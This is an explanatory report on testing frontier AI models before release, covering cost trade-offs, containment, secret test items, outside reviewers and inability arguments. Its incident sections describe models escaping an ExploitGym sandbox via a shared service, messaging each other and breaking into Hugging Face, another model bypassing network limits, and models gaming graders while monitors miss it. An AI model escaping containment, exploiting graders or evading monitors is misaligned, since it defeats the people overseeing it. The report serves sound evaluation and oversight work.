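Repeated runs are usually the best thing to cut first. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, running each of the 40 agent tasks 30 times gives about as much information about the model's average success rate as 77 independent runs. Running each task 10 times saves the developer $40,000 and still gives as much information as about 73 independent runs. Saving the same amount by dropping 27 tasks and running the rest 30 times each would reduce that to about 25. The network attack is an exception because the developer needs about 130 runs to show that the model almost never succeeds.

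The next tests to consider dropping are those that can't change the decision. If the developer is going to apply strict biological safeguards anyway, it can drop the trial with novices and save $90,000 and two weeks.

The developer can save another two weeks by giving outside testers a nearly final version as soon as the agent tasks are complete. The plan then takes six weeks and costs $277,000. But the released model may be more capable than the version the outsiders tested, as happened with GPT-4, so the developer should repeat a few of the hardest tasks on the final version.

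Cutting transcript reading would be a poor way to save money, since it costs $20,000 and guards against broken tasks, refusals and cheating in all the agent tests. If six weeks is still too long, the developer can treat every unfinished test as a positive result and keep the corresponding safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers not to promise customers or investors a firm release date, so they can still delay.

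### When to test

Before training a new model, the developer can test earlier models and small experimental ones to forecast the new model's abilities. These forecasts can miss abilities that appear only at a larger scale, so the developer also needs to run tests at regular intervals during training. If the results are worrying, the developer can pause training to find the cause, change the data or training method, or train a smaller model.

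A test at the end of training can't replace these earlier ones, because safety training may hide what the underlying model can do.

The agent and propensity tests have to come before internal use, because a model can cause serious harm without being released. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. During internal use, staff can give a model access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. A misaligned model with such access could put subtle flaws into the company's software, including the systems that monitor the model. If the developer waited until just before public release to test for this, the model might already have had months to do the damage.

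OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Release can be gradual, with access widening as evidence accumulates.

A model needs further testing when its developer retrains it or gives it new tools. OpenAI reconsiders its published safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A fixed interval helps because users can find new ways to use an unchanged model.

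### How models got out of their tests

The July attack began in a test called ExploitGym, in which models have to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandbox had no direct internet access, but models could install software from a shared internal service that did. The models used this service to leave messages for each other and to get out of the sandbox.

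An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled the service's outage in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs.

The design of the tasks also contributed to the attack. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of the 198 may have had no known solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks the models discussed on the message board during the attack. Many of the models already had the correct answer but continued the attack because they had read the benchmark's published scoring rules, which contained a further condition that OpenAI's own version didn't check.

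| What failed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| A shared service connected the sandbox to the internet | Stronger isolation, so that one compromised service is not enough to get out |
| The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests | Monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Models kept trying tasks that seemed impossible | More training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
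| Early warnings did not lead to action | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |

OpenAI also isolated the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to the Free Press Journal. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

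In September, another model bypassed its network restrictions. OpenAI had asked it to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a search tool that covered only stored web pages. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the model found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, an Indian news report, quotes the company's admission that it had assumed this was impossible in its safety case, a written argument that an activity is safe enough.

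This time, the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and someone began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

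In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that authorises every research job's requests for model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds of an instruction and denies all requests if it breaks down. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If detection again took 15 minutes and staff used the full 30, a run would end about 46 minutes after an escape.

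That would have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI replayed the attack with its new monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to improve the monitors, so the replay probably overstates how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack. The monitors also depend partly on models writing down their intentions.

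Other developers have had similar failures. In the four cases Anthropic found, a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. Ryan reports that the company has since hardened its test environments, paused many tests with internet access, and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

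### Designing tests with containment in mind

The incidents suggest some checks that a developer can make before each set of runs:

1. Try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and cancel the runs if it works. Telling the model that it has no internet access is not a safeguard.
2. Confirm that every task has a solution, and let the model report that it can't find one without losing more than it would for a wrong answer.
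3. Remove real passwords and personal data, and list every shared service that the environment can reach.
4. Name one person who can stop the runs without asking anyone else, and rehearse the stop.

Safeguards can also change what a test measures. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A propensity test meant to predict customers' experience should therefore include these safeguards. Capability tests often have to run without them, so they need stronger isolation and monitoring.

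eWeek puts the extra computing for this protection at 20% during development, which would add about $23,000 to the $117,000 of automated tests in the plan. The protection also limits what developers can test. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a stored copy of the web can't show how a model would deal with real strangers or services that change. Developers may therefore have to reserve open-world evaluations for models that have already done well in closed tests.

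### Keeping test items secret

A test loses its value if the model has seen the answers. Developers may train on published items by accident, or deliberately to pass an outside audit. Shevlane and colleagues compare the deliberate case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They recommend keeping some tests private and making sure these don't overlap much with the training data.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 supports this advice. The company said it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, but it had also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic corrected the mistake and reported scores from a semi-private set that it hadn't used in training. Without that set, it would have had no sound score to report.

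Models can also find the answers during a test. In one set of Claude Opus 4.6 results on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, Anthropic found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. On a battery of 40 tasks, three false successes would add 7.5 percentage points to the score.

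The July attack exposed test items too. Some of the models copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where future models might encounter it.

The quick tests become unreliable fastest, because developers run them on every checkpoint. Even if nobody trains on the items, a developer that keeps choosing the versions with the best scores may end up with models that only appear safe. The developer can reserve a second set of tasks for deciding on internal use and release, and withhold them from the people who train the model. A large difference between the two scores is a warning sign. For example, a model that solves 80% of 40 familiar tasks and 60% of 40 equally hard private ones has a 20-point gap, about twice the standard error.

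### Results that are dangerous to share

Testers sometimes produce information that could help an attacker. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- results, which may reveal that a new kind of attack is possible;
- test questions and answers, which someone could use to train another model;
- elicitation techniques, which may work on similar models;
- models that researchers have trained to be dangerous for the purpose of a test.

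Results can also affect competition, because a developer that learns a rival's unreleased model is far ahead may cut its own safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another promptly about important alignment problems, sharing only an outline of how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, developers could report only that a model has crossed a high threshold, and wait until release to share more.

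These limits make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. A reasonable compromise for the network attack in the plan is to publish the number of successes, the budget and a general description of the defences, but not the transcripts. Before testing starts, the developer should decide what it will publish, because it doesn't yet know whether the results will be embarrassing.

### What outside testers need

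Outside testers get much less time than they used to. They had six months with GPT-4, but by April 2025 OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with new models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. As recently as 2024, more than 100 outside testers used successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release, OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that testers now often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio narrowed its Astra assessment and still got a day less than OpenAI had agreed to.

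With so little time, testers can't design new tests for the model or find and fix faults in the ones they have. The four weeks in the plan match the 20-business-day standard for independent evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
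| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: they can study all the internal activity and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The level of access determines which methods testers can use. With word probabilities, they can forecast rare behaviour more efficiently, and with fine-tuning they can look for sandbagging. For the model in the plan, a tester with AL1 access could find a danger but would struggle to rule one out. Even at that level, the developer can provide a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning. Outsiders would also know where to look for gaps if they had the developer's own test results.

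More access also makes it easier to leak the model's design. Developers can limit the security risks with temporary accounts, records of what each tester does, and confidentiality agreements. They can also appoint one staff member to deal with the testers, so the work doesn't fall on the whole research team. Outside tests need containment as well. OpenAI promised to give Astra's testers guidance and security measures for the model's riskier capabilities.

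In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the problems of time and information, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it acknowledges that needing access to their unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

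Developers can also limit what outsiders examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff had first seen models using the message board in late May.

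## Judging whether the results support a release

A developer's report on a new model usually comes to a verdict, for example that the model has not crossed a threshold or that the risk is low. A board member, an outside evaluator or a regulator then has to decide whether to accept it. If the verdict is that the model can't cause a particular harm, it rests on an inability argument, which has five premises:

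1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. The test measures that ability.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed by a clear margin.
5. Nothing important will change before the next test.

The argument fails if any premise is false, although the model may still be harmless. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five premises, and the premises are independent. The chance that all five are true is 77% (0.95⁵). If one in ten models whose argument fails is dangerous, the remaining risk is about 2.3%.

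### Checking each premise

To support the first premise, a developer needs a written threat model and experts who have looked for ways to cause the harm without the ability. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the danger doesn't require full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field.

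For the second premise, the developer has to show that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have put the chance at 40%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

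The third premise needs a full account of elicitation, including the model version, tools, attempts and budget. A reviewer can also look for outsiders who got better results from the same model. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, describes such a case in his 2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had scored it at 0.51. Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, didn't explain why.

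The fourth premise requires the developer to state what score would indicate danger and show that the model is well below it, even after allowing for statistical error. OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking abilities partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level puzzles. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say how many would be sufficient. OpenAI also reported four biology tests of its o3 model. One was close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold without explaining why. Stein-Perlman writes that these results seem to suggest o3 did have dangerous biological abilities, and that they certainly don't rule them out.

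The fifth premise depends on how fast the ability is growing. Developers hope that a weaker, harmless version of a dangerous ability will appear first and give them time to act. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow so quickly that it appears before the next scheduled test, or the two may appear together because the same improvement causes both. The first has become more likely. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If progress doubles in speed, a safety margin meant to last six months lasts three.

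Developers sometimes apply an old conclusion to a new model. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. However, Opus 4.8 did better on two biological tests in the system card, one on evading the screening of DNA orders and one on making predictions about RNA. Anthropic gave these results little weight. They may well be unimportant, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in the one ability an attacker needs. The old conclusion therefore applies only if the new model is no stronger in any relevant ability.

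### When the model passes

If the model succeeds at the dangerous tasks in the tests, its developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm. The developer has to show that safeguards would stop people from misusing the model, and that the model itself would not cause the harm.

By late 2026, the leading developers had reached this point in some fields but not in others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so the case for release depended on safeguards and on restricting access to its full hacking abilities. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). It treats its best models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it relies on safeguards for known weapons but still uses an inability argument for novel ones.

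That second argument became easier to make in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote CB-2. A model used to meet the threshold if it could help people create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that they would otherwise need. This is a higher bar, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Opus 4.8 fell short of the new version, but that does not show that it would have fallen short of the old one.

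A safeguards argument needs evidence that the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them. With its filters on, Opus 4.8's score on one hacking test fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. But the test measured the filters under normal use, so it doesn't show how well they would work against a determined attacker.

The same system card also shows how much persistence can matter. Attackers given 200 attempts to manipulate Opus 4.8 while it operated a computer succeeded 57% of the time despite the safeguards, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 57% rate would imply about a 0.4% chance of success per attempt. A developer who tested only single attempts could then report that the safeguards stopped more than 99% of attacks, even though a persistent attacker would probably succeed.

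Strong safeguards also block some legitimate use. In a reply to critics that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's biological filters are so strict that biologists joke about them. He says Anthropic accepts the false alarms because it has seen worrying results in uplift trials, and has detected and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. He adds that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Stein-Perlman doubted in 2025 that test results would affect such decisions much in practice, but the Mythos delay is good evidence that they sometimes do.

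For harm caused by the model itself, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines arguments about inability, conduct and safeguards. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. It is least confident in the safeguards when a model has a hidden goal that influences its behaviour everywhere, and thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. The argument therefore depends most on the alignment tests in the case where a mistake would be most dangerous. How far to trust those tests depends on the assessment reliability discussed earlier.

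Monitoring gives only partial protection because models do not write down everything that influences them. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8's written reasoning included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader in about 0.5% of episodes. The figures come from different methods and some of the cases were harmless, but they suggest that a monitor reading only the written reasoning would miss many cases.

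### What happened when outsiders reviewed the reports

METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It based its conclusion on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

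Those months of use could not have informed the decision to release the model. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR formally began its review on 6 March and published the result on 8 May. The conclusion turned out to be reasonable, but a reviewer who had only the report on release day should have asked for more evidence.

By contrast, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report on the same model, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis could have improved some parts.

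After METR reviewed the survey, Anthropic agreed to correct its summary. METR expected Anthropic to state in the revised report that one of the 16 people had never directly answered the main question. It prepared a second version of its review on that assumption and dropped its complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It still found the evidence inadequate because the correction did not make the survey more informative.

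The dispute over the August report was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

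A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low, because the warning is meant to come before the danger. But a developer that misses the warning loses the time it was meant to provide. A reviewer should therefore judge separately whether the risk is low and whether the model has crossed the threshold, even if the report presents these conclusions together.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for METR's findings. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted much of what they found. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their own research,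 which would increase the danger. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

His concern about competitors is reasonable, but the company that decides what to redact also benefits from a favourable reading of the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic could partly answer this objection by showing the full evidence to a second reviewer it did not choose.

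The terms of these reviews have improved. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report and of the October review of its misalignment case by Jurkovic and colleagues. Under the terms stated for the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

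No rule requires Anthropic to obtain such reviews. Thezvi notes that its policy since February has been to publish a risk report every three to six months and to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but according to thezvi it had not.

A review of this kind tests the developer's argument and can miss dangers the developer never mentioned. In an independent assessment, outsiders build their own case from the evidence. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies. An independent assessment takes more access and time, but it is less limited by the developer's choice of topics.

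Reviewers also depend on the people who write the reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. His resignation gives a reviewer reason to ask whether the staff agreed with the published conclusion, though it does not show that any particular test result was wrong.

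### The limits of testing before release

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities or reliably forecast those of its successors. One reason is that a model can learn from information it receives while working, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in tests might learn what it lacks during a real attempt.

They are more optimistic about testing for misuse, where testers only have to outdo the attackers, than for misalignment, where testers need to know how the model would behave in untested situations. A honeypot test can reveal misalignment if the model takes the bait, but a model that passes may still be misaligned.

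Barnett and Thiergart conclude that test results can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", but that developers shouldn't wait for that point. This advice is sound for the strongest models but too pessimistic about weaker ones. If a model fails badly at a task the harm requires, even after testers have tried hard to draw out the ability, an amateur is very unlikely to get it to succeed.

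The International AI Safety Report 2026 by Bengio, Clare and colleagues warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. It adds that models have become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them. Developers can reduce both problems with better tests, but they still need to monitor the model after release and be able to withdraw it.

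### Reporting standards and the law

Some of the failures described above are in the reporting, and a developer could fix them without running another test. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, covers six subjects: the test's relevance to the threat, its design and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the results of people or other models for comparison, and the interpretation. A report that met the standard would let readers see how the developer got from a score to a conclusion, but the conclusion could still be wrong if the test itself was poor.

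NIST's guidance on misuse risk is broader. It advises developers to make sure they have managed the risk before releasing a model, and to be open about how they did so. Developers follow both documents voluntarily.

The legal duties mostly concern disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside tests or set a score that would block a release. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

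A law that makes developers follow their own framework can only be as strict as the framework. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised Anthropic for adopting a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he considers weaker than its main policy, with no binding rules on how models are used internally. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. The state laws may also not last. thezvi describes a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have replaced significant parts of these laws.

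Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models and their reasons for considering those risks acceptable. They must also generally bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Signing is voluntary, but the duty under the EU's AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding.

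In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are emerging in state laws and in Congress, but that organisations such as METR still get access only when a company allows it. A reviewer therefore can't assume that someone independent has checked a developer's conclusion just because the developer complies with the law.

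### Questions for a reviewer

Each of these questions would have exposed a weakness in a real report or in the evidence behind it:

1. *What result would have changed the conclusion?* Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but, according to Stein-Perlman's critique, did not say what scores would have been worrying.
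2. *Has the developer already called this test uninformative?* For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that a LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It did not repeat the warning in its report on the Claude 4 models.
3. *How many attempts did the model get?* Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
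4. *Did the developer check reassuring answers as carefully as worrying ones?* In the survey about Opus 4.6, five people initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but noted that the practice could make the risk look lower than it was.
5. *Were the safeguards working for the whole period?* In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. It then revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.
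6. *Did the developer search all the relevant records?* The first search by Anthropic for real break-ins during tests missed one of the four incidents. The company came across the missing transcripts only while preparing material for METR.
7. *Does the conclusion depend on evidence that readers can't see?* METR reported in November that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. According to thezvi, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.
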